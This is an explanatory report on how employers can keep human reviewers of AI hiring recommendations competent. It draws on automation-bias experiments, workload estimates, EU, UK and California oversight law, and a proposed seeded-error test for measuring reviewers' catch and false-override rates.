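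Experts may behave differently from online workers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions alongside the image, and eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its conclusions from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. On the findings with the clearest right answers, those who diagnosed first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, differences this small are uncertain.

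Recording a diagnosis first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied widely. But those who did so changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those on which the AI had disagreed with them. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they would probably have done better by changing more. They also rated its help as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

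Reviewers who judge a case first may still abandon a correct judgement once they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first got the case right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its view. But after the first group saw the wrong advice, 43% gave the right final answer, which wasn't significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the advice from the start. In the two cases where the AI was right, 35% got both right before seeing its view, compared with 63% after seeing it.

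Martin's software should therefore keep both of his scores. If he gives Joan 80, sees the AI's 61 and drops to 65, his employer can ask what evidence changed his mind. If the software saves only the 65, nobody will know that he disagreed at first.

Reviews of this research don't settle how well forcing works. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists it among the methods with positive effects, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

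The reviewer's skill matters too. In a computer simulation, *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) found that having the human judge first worked better when the human was a high performer. A simulation can't show how recruiters behave, but the result makes sense because a first judgement is only worth protecting if it is reasonably good.

### A ranking before or after the hiring choice

Langer, König and Busch (2020) tested the order on a personnel selection task in *Changing the means of managerial work*. They asked 122 people in Germany, 71% of them students, to choose sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to recordings of about a minute in which six applicants introduced themselves, and then picked one applicant.

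One group chose without help. Another first saw a ranking that put two applicants in each of three categories, A, B and C. The last group chose, then saw the same ranking and could change their choice.

| | No ranking | Ranking first | Own choice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an A applicant, round one | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| Chose an A applicant, round five | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Seconds taken, round one | 423 | 442 | 466 |
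| Seconds taken, round five | 277 | 260 | 274 |
| Satisfaction with the decision, round five (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.74 | 5.93 |
| Belief in own ability to select staff, before and after (1–7) | 4.62 → 5.07 | 4.44 → 4.78 | 4.61 → 5.30 |

The differences in accuracy and time weren't statistically significant. By the fourth round almost everyone was choosing an A applicant, which left little room for a ranking to help. But those who chose first were more satisfied with their decisions across the rounds, and their belief in their own ability grew more.

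That growing belief doesn't show that people became more skilled. The ranking matched their first choice 84% of the time, so they may have taken the agreement as praise. The ranking was also always right, so nobody had to catch an error. A recruiter using a real screening tool might feel just as reassured when he and the AI had made the same mistake.

The satisfaction result and the complaints about forcing designs don't necessarily conflict, because the questions were different. Langer and colleagues asked people how they felt about their decision, while the radiologists rated the AI's usefulness. Martin could plausibly be prouder of his shortlist and less impressed with the software. That would be good for his morale, but his employer might question whether the software was worth paying for.

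### Recruiters who search after seeing the AI's list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, AI recommends candidates first, but recruiters do more than approve its list. The company has a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and in 2023 it introduced a tool that recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can check the list or skip it, and those who check it usually then search the database themselves. All recruiters keep final responsibility for whom they contact.

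Kaya and Bogers analysed 27 months of this work, from April 2023 to July 2025, in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* Recruiters checked the AI's list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695. They made about 1.35 million contacts in all. For an average vacancy, they saw 106 candidates in the results, opened 24 CVs and contacted 23 people.

To compare the sexes, the researchers divided the share of available women who made each list by the share of available men who did. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.8 means that a woman was 80% as likely as a man to be on the list.

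| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone: its top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Human alone: recruiter skipped the list and searched | 0.813 |
| Both: everyone contacted after the recruiter checked the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found in the recruiter's own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Women were under-represented every way, but least when recruiters checked the list and then searched. The improvement over recruiters alone is 0.041. (The paper's text puts it at 0.063, which is the gap for the later searches only.)

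The combination may have helped less than this suggests, because recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry. The AI's top recommendations scored 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters checked them and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped them. Differences between the vacancies could therefore account for much of the 0.041 gap. The gap between the AI alone and the recruiters who checked its list is much larger and harder to explain this way.

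The results also differed widely between occupations, which the averages don't show. Women were over-represented in only 13 of the 87 occupations. In childcare, women had 64% of the CVs but were 0.73 times as likely as men to hear from a recruiter. In executive management, where men had 75% of the CVs, women were 1.39 times as likely as men to hear from one. An employer that checks its own results should look at each occupation separately.

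Attention may also matter. When recruiters worked without the list, the ratio was 0.687 among candidates they saw, 0.693 among those they opened and 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny made the selection fairer, and that busy months, when recruiters had instructions to spend less time on each job, explain some of the fluctuation. They didn't test either idea directly. Jobindex also hid names, photos and gender from recruiters, so the results may not apply to a company that shows them.

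The study measured gender balance among the people contacted. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, so it is unknown whether the combination found better staff or caught more of the AI's errors. More balanced lists didn't attract fewer interested replies, which is some reassurance. Kaya works for Jobindex.

The way the work is organised is still worth copying, for a reason unrelated to gender. A reviewer who only approves or rejects the people on a shortlist can't rescue a strong candidate the AI left out, but one who also searches can. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she still had to run manual searches to find the best candidates. If Martin had to look for three more people outside the AI's top 15, he might find Joan.

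### Five hours of unaided work a month

Martin's employer has ten recruiters and receives about 2,000 applications a month. If they assess 5% of these before seeing any AI output, at three minutes each, the work takes five hours a month. Each recruiter would spend half an hour assessing ten applications. The table shows how much time more demanding schemes would take.

| Scheme | Recruiters' time per month |
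|---|---|
| One recruiter assesses 100 applications unaided | 5 hours |
| Two recruiters assess each of the 100 | 10 hours |
| The two also discuss 20 disagreements for ten minutes each | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| One recruiter assesses all 2,000 unaided | 100 hours |

The last row shows why few employers will ask reviewers for a first judgement on every application. Even a 30-second wait before each AI score, one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested, would add up to almost 17 hours a month.

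The choice of applications matters as much as the number. Choosing half of them at random would show how recruiters and the AI compare on ordinary cases. The other half could be low-ranked applications and ones from people with unusual careers, which recruiters otherwise stop seeing. After scoring each application, the recruiter should look at the AI's output and apply the same rules as for everybody else, so that an applicant's chances don't depend on whether she is in the sample.

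Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of how well reviewers score unaided. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who had worked with a faulty AI kept making its mistakes in a later phase. On the type of sample the AI had got wrong, they made errors 24% of the time, or 15% if they had been warned, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. If Martin's unaided scores match the AI's, he may be right, or he may have picked up its mistakes. A colleague's independent score, checked against the criteria, is a better comparison.

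Nobody has established that 5% is enough to maintain a recruiter's skill. The Polish endoscopists kept doing many examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell, though the cause is disputed. The five hours are easier to justify as a way to notice a decline early, and they are few enough that an employer could double them if recruiters' scores get worse.

### Approving the rubric before anyone scores an applicant

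Martin and the head of finance could follow the same order for the rubric, writing down their own criteria before looking at what the AI's draft adds. If they start from the draft, they are likely to tidy its wording and accept its definition of the job.

Both should approve it line by line, and each line should name the task it relates to. The line about continuous recent experience would fail this check, and so would the stray item in the AI-written rubric that one recruiting team used without reviewing it.

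Half an hour spent on the rubric for 140 applicants is about 13 seconds per applicant. If someone changes the rubric later, the employer should rescore everyone, so that nobody can alter a criterion to suit one applicant.

### Time and reasons for each review

Reviewers need time to open the evidence, though the students who judged résumés without a time limit did little better when the advice was wrong. A high volume of applications leaves less time for each. *Better Together* notes that recruiters who receive thousands of applications have to do some filtering by rule of thumb, and that those with AI reports can base their rule on them. If the ten recruiters share 40 hours of screening time a month, they can give 2,000 applications 72 seconds each, or 800 applications three minutes each.

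It is probably better for reviewers to spend three minutes each on fewer applicants, provided the employer chooses those applicants sensibly. It could pick those close to the cut-off, those with missing or contradictory facts, and a random sample of the rest. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends testing a similar arrangement, in which the system refers some cases to a person or asks for more information. The employer would then have to say openly that software alone had sorted the other 1,200.

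Many review screens make agreement the easier option. Agudo and colleagues modelled the screen in their study on a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The system has one button to confirm its assessment and another to modify it, so officials never have to state their own view. According to reports the researchers cite, officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend.

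An HR system has the same problem if accepting a score takes one click and changing it requires writing a paragraph. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove the imbalance, but at 20 seconds per reason, 2,000 decisions a month would take 11 hours. A quicker rule is to ask for a reason for every override and for one acceptance in ten, chosen at random after the reviewer has decided. The reviewer should cite evidence from the file, because "good fit" or "agree with score" could apply to anyone.

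The evidence for requiring reviewers to give reasons is thin. Surati and colleagues propose that recruiters explain their thinking before they see AI output, and that employers reward meaningful checks, but they didn't test either idea. In the hiring experiment with planted errors, people who expected to justify their decisions didn't check significantly more. Written reasons would at least give a manager or a rejected applicant something to examine.

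### Who hears an objection

Martin's objection needs to reach someone who can change the ranking and who doesn't lose a bonus if the vacancy takes a day longer to fill. His own manager may not be the right person. The employer should name this person, set a deadline such as one working day, and let Martin hold the shortlist open until then. If the fault lies in the rubric or the software, the same person should be able to have every affected applicant rescored.

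A second opinion shouldn't depend entirely on Martin's willingness to ask for one. The radiologists who diagnosed first were less inclined to ask a colleague when the AI disagreed with them, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. The software could send an application to another recruiter whenever the reviewer's first score and the AI's differ by more than, say, 15 points. The second recruiter should see neither score. If this happened with 20 of the 100 unaided cases, the second reviews would take an hour a month.

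The second reader won't always side with Martin, and shouldn't, because an objection can be right about one applicant and unfair to the others, as with the sales manager's intern. Someone has to weigh both concerns, then tell the recruiter who objected what they decided and why. Recruiters who never hear back will probably stop objecting.

### How juniors gain experience

If AI takes over the reading that new recruiters used to learn from, the employer has to give some of it back to them. Surati and colleagues suggest building friction into how recruiters use AI from the time they are hired.

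A new recruiter could begin by scoring 20 applications a week without AI, which takes an hour, and spend another half an hour going through them with a senior colleague. Once her scores and reasons are close to the agreed standard, she would start seeing the AI's output after scoring each application herself. Later she would review live recommendations, with a colleague checking a sample. She should move to each new stage when she is ready, not after a fixed number of months. She should also sit in on phone interviews and conversations with hiring managers, because a résumé alone can't teach her what a payroll manager does at the end of the tax year.

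This plan is based on the experiments on learning, in which people who got hints or explanations mostly learned more than those who got answers. None of those experiments followed junior recruiters through their first year. The plan also makes a junior less productive at first and takes about two hours of a senior recruiter's time each month. If an employer judges both of them on vacancies filled, the sessions will soon stop.

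### Targets that defeat the scheme

Speed targets do the most obvious damage to reviewers' judgement. If Martin had to review 60 applications an hour, he could satisfy a rule about scoring first by typing 50 for everyone and waiting for the AI's score. The records would contain a first score for every applicant, but none would reflect his judgement. Langer and colleagues suggest that bonuses for completing as many tasks as possible could lead people to follow recommendations blindly. One agency recruiter told Surati and colleagues that some recruiters were cutting corners by using AI to polish candidates' résumés before sending them to employers, which backfired at interview.

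A quota for overrides can be as harmful as a speed target. Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a reviewer can confidently identify 35 of its 100 mistakes. If he overrides only those, 935 decisions are right. If his employer expects 100 overrides as proof of independence, he has to find 65 more. If he picks them at random, about 61 will reverse a correct recommendation and 4 will fix a mistake. That leaves about 878 correct decisions, fewer than the 900 with no review.

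Penalties for disagreement are less obvious. If a manager questions every override but never an acceptance, recruiters learn that accepting is safer. They may even start to guess the AI's score and enter it as their own, which would also ruin the unaided sample. Recruiters get a similar message from a company-wide goal to use more AI, like the one a recruiter described to Surati and colleagues, unless the employer says plainly that unaided work counts too.

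These effects are predictions based on the incentives, since none of the experiments varied targets or penalties for HR reviewers. An employer can reduce the risk by keeping unaided scores out of pay decisions, questioning acceptances as often as overrides, and judging reviewers on tests with known answers rather than on how often they disagree with the AI.

### A few specialists or every recruiter

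The employer could give all this work to two specialist reviewers instead of spreading it across ten recruiters. Each specialist would assess 50 applications a month without the AI's help, compared with ten for each recruiter. If the AI is wrong about one application in ten, a specialist would see about five of its errors a month and a recruiter only one. Specialists would learn the software's faults sooner, and they could report to someone other than the manager who wants the vacancy filled.

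The employer could also choose reviewers who are good at catching the AI's errors. In the bail research, only about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm when overruling it. If recruiters differ as much, two well-chosen reviewers might improve on the AI's decisions, while ten average ones would make them worse. Jobindex found that differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, but that figure doesn't measure how well each recruiter catches errors.

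The main objection to relying on two specialists is that they see only the applications that reach them. If the other eight recruiters stop reading applications closely, they won't notice that Joan's deserves a second look, and may assume that the specialists have checked it. Two people are also unlikely to know payroll, engineering and cybersecurity equally well. If one resigns while the other is on holiday, the employer will have nobody who can judge an applicant without AI.

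A mix of general recruiters and specialists seems best for an employer of this size. Every recruiter would keep enough skill to check a fact, recognise an odd result and refer it. The ten applications a month that they review unaided are meant to maintain that skill. The specialists would handle disputed cases, review rubrics and look for patterns across applicants, and recruiters could take turns in the role for six months or a year. A company with one recruiter can't divide the work this way, but it could swap a few anonymised applications with a similar firm or pay an outside assessor to score a sample.

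Specialists would be less useful in appraisal and promotion, though this is an extrapolation from hiring. Most of the evidence about an employee is what the manager remembers, and a specialist who reads only the AI's summary can't supply it. The manager should write their own assessment, with examples, before opening the AI's draft. A specialist could then check whether the manager had applied the same standard to everyone in the team.

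## Testing reviewers and meeting the legal standard

From December 2027, EU law will require many employers to assign competent people to review AI recommendations. The law doesn't define competence or say how to check for it. Employers can get useful evidence by giving reviewers test cases with known errors, although a test small enough to be practical leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one reviewer's competence.

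### The rules in December 2026

The table separates binding rules from guidance, which shows how authorities interpret the law but doesn't bind the courts.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Binding | Employers take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Vendors design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it |
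| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Employers choose reviewers with competence, training, authority and support |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | A person takes part in decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Guidance | That person has the authority and competence to change the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Binding | Extra safeguards apply unless a person is meaningfully involved |
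| California privacy regulations | Adopted, with duties from 1 January 2027 | Extra duties apply unless a reviewer meets three conditions |

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act also lists promotion, dismissal and performance appraisal, so its legal duties cover these directly, even though most of the research concerns hiring.

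These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If Martin's employer keeps using a product launched in 2026, Article 26 might not apply to it for years.

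Once it does apply, the employer must choose reviewers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The employer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using the system.

The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly places duties on the vendor. The system must allow reviewers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias. Martin should therefore be able to find out what Joan Pryce's 61 points mean and disregard them.

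Article 4 already applies, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it. Employers must take measures suited to their staff and the way they use AI to support AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, so an employer could probably comply by offering Martin a sensible course, even if he learned nothing from it.

Human approval does not take an employer's software out of the high-risk category under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants, which is still high-risk even if an HR manager approves the final hire. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's amended text lets member states give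 workers more protection, so national law may be stricter.

### Human involvement under data protection law

Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

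An employer can't avoid the prohibition by having someone approve every score without checking it. The official guidelines say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider information besides the AI's output. A recruiter who never opens the files below the top 15 probably wouldn't meet that description.

Even a score that a person uses later may count as a decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender draws on strongly. A screening score that recruiters nearly always follow might also count, but the case concerned credit, not hiring.

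The UK changed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act sets no test of the reviewer's competence, but anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Employers may make many solely automated decisions, but they must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

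California's definition is more specific. Under privacy regulations adopted in September 2025, human involvement means that the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

The regulations cover hiring, promotion and dismissal at businesses subject to the state's privacy law. If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the software falls outside the rules on automated decisions. The first condition therefore gives employers a reason to have competent reviewers, but doesn't impose a general duty to employ them. The regulations don't explain how to test whether a reviewer meets that condition.

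Other American rules mostly concern the software or the applicant's rights. Illinois bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to give notice when they use AI. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools. Neither law sets a standard for the reviewer. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, gave people an appeal, with human review where technically feasible, but it didn't define the reviewer's competence either. The state has since postponed that law, so employers there need to check the current version.

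### Competence without a definition

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody explains how to provide a competent human or enforce the requirement to provide one. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, because the Act provides for penalties and has national authorities supervise employers. But an inspector would have no official test, pass mark or minimum number of training hours for judging Martin.

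Levitina similarly criticizes both the GDPR and the AI Act for not making employers show that their reviewers are competent, which means the competence requirement may exist only on paper. She recommends written standards for reviewers and periodic assessments of their performance. She suggests including these in the AI Act's impact assessments, which only certain employers must carry out.

The duty concerning automation bias has another weakness. The vendor must make reviewers aware of the bias, but the employer controls many of its causes, such as workload (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A vendor might simply add a warning to the screen. In the hiring experiment with planted errors, a warning made people check more but did not significantly improve their choices.

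More detail may come. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal article on fairness and the Act, mentions an international standard on human oversight in development. Meanwhile, an employer can turn the legal wording into criteria it can check. The table suggests one way to do this, which no authority has approved.

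| What the law mentions | What the employer can check |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system's limits | Whether the reviewer can predict which résumés the software will misread |
| Interpreting its output | Whether he answers factual questions about a results screen correctly |
| Awareness of automation bias | Whether his judgement gets worse when he sees a wrong recommendation |
| Competence to override | His catch rate and false override rate |
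| Authority | Whether a justified correction actually changes the ranking |
| Support | How much time he gets, and who answers his questions |

### Building a seeded-error test

Suppose Martin's employer wants 160 test cases, 40 of them with a seeded error. They would take Martin eight hours at three minutes each, or 40 minutes a month for a year. The procedure below is a proposal based on the experiments described earlier, and nobody has validated it for HR reviewers.

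1. **Collect cases that can't affect a live applicant.** The employer uses applications for closed vacancies, without names and contact details, or writes synthetic ones. It checks that data protection rules allow it to reuse the real applications, and it runs the test in a separate copy of the software.
2. **Fix the right answers.** Two payroll managers and an outside assessor independently decide whether each applicant should get an interview. They don't see the AI's output. A case goes into the test only if all three agree and can point to the evidence.
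3. **Add the recommendations.** In 120 cases, the recommendation matches the experts' answer. In the other 40 it is wrong. Half the errors reject a good applicant and half recommend an unsuitable one.
4. **Run the test under normal conditions.** Martin uses his usual screen at his usual speed. He accepts or changes each recommendation and gives a short reason.
5. **Count both kinds of result.** The employer works out how many errors he corrected and how many correct recommendations he spoiled.
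6. **Repeat the exercise without AI.** Martin judges a matched set of cases with no recommendation.

The employer can write the synthetic cases as Roy and colleagues did, by removing required qualifications from a baseline résumé. Some errors should match the software's known faults, such as misread employment dates. Others should be unfamiliar, so that Martin can't do well just by memorising a list from his course.

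The employer also has to decide beforehand how to treat an accurate recommendation that relies on an unlawful criterion. Scoring these cases separately is best, because a single catch rate would not show that a reviewer might be excellent at spotting missing certificates but never notice that a rule excludes one group.

A reviewer's reasons matter too. If Martin rescues a good applicant because he liked the layout of her résumé, the result is right but he hasn't meaningfully challenged the AI's recommendation. The employer should count the correction in his catch rate and record the poor reason next to it.

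### What 14 out of 40 means

Martin corrects 14 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 35%. With different cases of the same kind, he might have corrected 11 or 18. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying catch rates that fit his result reasonably well. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is 0.35, n is 40 errors and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from roughly 22% to 50%, so Martin probably misses at least half of errors like these. The employer can't tell whether he catches a quarter of them or nearly half.

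He also changes 12 of the 120 correct recommendations, a false override rate of 10% (interval 6% to 17%). He ends the test with 122 right answers, two more than the AI alone, so he seems to help slightly.

That impression could be wrong, because a quarter of the test recommendations contain errors and the real software may make fewer. If the software is right 90% of the time, the accuracy condition given earlier requires Martin's catch rate to be more than nine times his false override rate. It is only three and a half times as high, and even the most favourable ends of the two intervals, 50% and 6%, aren't enough. If he behaves the same way in live work, his reviews make the results worse. If the software is right 75% of the time, his catch rate has to be only more than three times his false override rate, and the test is too small to tell whether he helps.

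A larger test would give a narrower range but take much longer. The assumptions behind the table are the same catch rate, three correct recommendations for every error, and three minutes per case.

| Seeded errors | Errors corrected | 95% interval | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 18% to 57% | 4 hours |
| 40 | 14 | 22% to 50% | 8 hours |
| 100 | 35 | 26% to 45% | 20 hours |
| 200 | 70 | 29% to 42% | 40 hours |

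Reviewers' scores can differ by chance, so the employer should be careful when comparing them. If a colleague corrects 20 of the 40 errors, she scores higher than Martin, but two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about one time in six, assuming their results are independent. The highest scorer among ten recruiters has probably had some luck, so the employer should test her again before making her a specialist reviewer.

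If a score of 14 out of 40 came from ten recruiters who each saw four errors, it could be used to estimate the team's average catch rate but would reveal almost nothing about any one recruiter. A recruiter who caught one error out of four could have an underlying catch rate anywhere from 5% to 70%.

If all ten recruiters saw the same 40 errors and caught 140 out of a possible 400, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 40%. That is too narrow, because the answers aren't independent. Recruiters tend to catch the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, so testing more recruiters can't make up for having too few different errors.

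A poor result is a reason to look at the errors Martin missed and retrain him, but it isn't strong enough evidence to dismiss him or cut his pay.

### Testing without the AI

The unaided cases help to explain a low catch rate, and so help to determine what training a reviewer needs. Suppose Martin judges 40 applications that closely match the ones with seeded errors, but sees no recommendations. If he gets 30 right, he can usually judge such applicants, and the wrong recommendations are probably swaying him. If he gets 21 right, he is doing little better than guessing and needs to learn more about the job.

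Repeating unaided tests can also reveal a loss of skill. The first test should take place before the employer introduces the AI. If the AI is already in use, a test now still gives the employer a baseline for next year's.

Suppose Martin judges ten unaided test cases a month and gets 96 of 120 right (80%) in the first year, then 84 (70%) in the second. Even if his skill hadn't changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 14. The employer should look more closely, but it can't yet be sure that he has got worse. A similar fall across all ten recruiters would be much less likely to occur by chance.

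The second year's cases must be new to Martin and about as difficult as the first year's. The employer can prepare two sets of cases, give each set to half the recruiters in the first year, and swap them in the second. A decline in scores still wouldn't prove that AI caused it. The company may have started hiring for unfamiliar jobs, just as the Polish endoscopists may have started seeing different patients. A comparison with recruiters who don't use AI would help, if the company still has any.

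An unaided test also has to exclude other chatbots. McClune describes a 404 Media report that several contractors lost their jobs after using AI for work that involved grading the answers of OpenAI's models. A recruiter who feels unsure might be tempted to use AI in a test too.

### Overrides, certificates and confidence

Employers already have records that look like evidence of competent review. The number of overrides is the easiest to collect and among the least informative. Imagine two recruiters who each change 16 of the 160 test recommendations:

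| | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 16 | 16 |
| Errors corrected | 14 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 2 | 14 |
| Right answers out of 160 (AI alone: 120) | 132 | 108 |

An inspector who saw only the first row would think the reviewers were equally good. A low number of changes also doesn't prove that a reviewer defers to the AI, because someone who examines 50 good recommendations should accept all 50. A recruiter who never changes anything is still worth investigating.

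A course certificate shows that Martin attended, and perhaps that he passed a quiz. It may help the employer show that it has supported AI literacy under Article 4. But it is weak evidence of competence under Article 26, since the doctors in Pakistan did substantially worse with faulty advice even after 20 hours of AI training.

Self-rated confidence is no better, as the overconfident HR managers in Germany showed. It is still worth recording with each test answer, so the employer can compare it with whether the answer was right. If Martin is as confident when he misses an error as when he catches one, telling him to ask for help whenever he feels unsure won't be enough.

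The catch rate is also misleading on its own. A recruiter who rejects every recommendation catches all 40 errors but has a false override rate of 100%.

### Limits of the test

Experts disagree about many applicants. Suppose the three experts look at 200 cases and agree on only 160. The employer drops the other 40, which probably include the difficult judgements where it most wants an expert reviewer. The test then shows how well Martin catches clear mistakes, but shows little about how well he judges close cases. The employer could still use the disputed cases for unscored discussion.

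The experts may be wrong even when they all agree. All three might undervalue people with career breaks, and Martin would then lose marks for treating Joan fairly. Reviewers should be able to challenge an answer, and the employer should correct the answer key when the reviewer is right.

People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Martin might read every test application carefully and then go back to skimming the live ones. The employer can check for this by comparing his speed in the two settings. If he spends four minutes on each test application and 70 seconds on each live one, his catch rate at work is probably lower than in the test.

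Telling reviewers that the tests exist and spreading the cases over the year is safer than hiding invented applicants among real ones, though the results may overstate how well reviewers perform. Hidden applicants would make the test more realistic, but they could push a real applicant off the shortlist or take up a hiring manager's time.

Rare errors are harder to test for. If the software is wrong about 2% of applicants, a realistic set of 160 cases would contain about three errors. To include 40 errors, the employer would need 2,000 cases, which would take each reviewer 100 hours. A practical test therefore has to contain far more errors than real work does, and finding them often is likely to keep reviewers more alert than they would be at work.

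*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as AI improves, its errors become rarer and harder for trusting reviewers to notice. A reviewer who caught 35% of errors when a quarter of the recommendations were wrong might catch a smaller share when only one in 50 is wrong. The employer can partly check this by giving some reviewers a set of recommendations with few errors and pooling their results.

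### Should the law require tests?

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) argued, while the AI Act was still a draft, for mandatory tests of human oversight in every high-risk use. The tests would show whether people can judge the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest version would compare the results under human oversight with what would have happened without it.

He argues that the law relies on human reviewers to prevent harm, although they often fail to correct bad advice and sometimes spoil good advice. A vendor has to show that its system meets the Act's requirements, so it seems odd to assume that the human safeguard works.

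Walter also cites an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton. After reading a simple explanation of a biased algorithm, more people could identify the bias, but on average their decisions didn't improve. Feedback on past decisions improved both their ability to identify the bias and their decisions. A legal test that only required reviewers to identify a faulty recommendation could therefore pass people who wouldn't know what to do about it.

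An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine on the draft Act went further and called for randomised trials as part of the assessment that high-risk systems undergo before sale. In a trial for recruitment software, some recruiters would work with the AI and others without it. The final Act requires no such trials.

Testing before sale would have a weakness in recruitment, because the Act makes the vendor responsible for this assessment and doesn't require an outside body to check it. The vendor would have an interest in passing, and might test alert recruiters with plenty of time. The result would be a poor guide to how Martin performs with 140 applications and a deadline on Friday. Laux and Ruschemeier's point about the causes of automation bias suggests that the employer has to do some of the testing.

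They also raise an objection to the whole idea. For many decisions nobody can establish the right answer, so it is hard to prove that a reviewer was biased. Seeded errors avoid this problem by using cases with clear answers. But a legal test based on them might encourage employers to train people to check dates and certificates and to neglect judgements that are harder to mark.

A badly designed test could also make decisions worse. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act's focus on automation bias may encourage vendors to design systems that make people correct the AI too often. A legally required test that counted only missed errors would have the same effect on reviewers, so any such test should also count false overrides.

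Cost is a serious objection for small employers. The EU has just relaxed the AI literacy duty, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. A firm with one recruiter and five vacancies a year can't reasonably assemble 160 cases and three experts. A trade association could provide shared cases for common jobs. However, those cases wouldn't match each employer's criteria or software, and the answers would eventually leak.

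Detailed rules could also become out of date. In a doctoral thesis outline, *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, Baldini warns that rigid standards may prevent organisations from adapting oversight to their circumstances, and suggests trying out oversight methods under a regulator's supervision.

Proposals also differ on what should happen after a failed test. Walter would limit or prohibit human oversight that doesn't prevent harm. Software alone could then decide on Joan's application, and she might lose the person who could hear her objection. Walter's proposal would also conflict with the Act's present requirement for human oversight. The article in The Parliament Magazine instead proposes keeping the AI system out of use if human oversight can't prevent its biases, which could mean that a recruiter reads Joan's résumé without AI.

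A fixed pass mark would be hard to justify, because the catch rate a reviewer needs depends on their false override rate and the AI's accuracy. A more workable law would require larger employers to test their reviewers regularly, report both rates with their uncertainty, and explain what they changed after a poor result. No one has yet shown that this would improve hiring decisions, so a regulator should try it with a few volunteer employers first.
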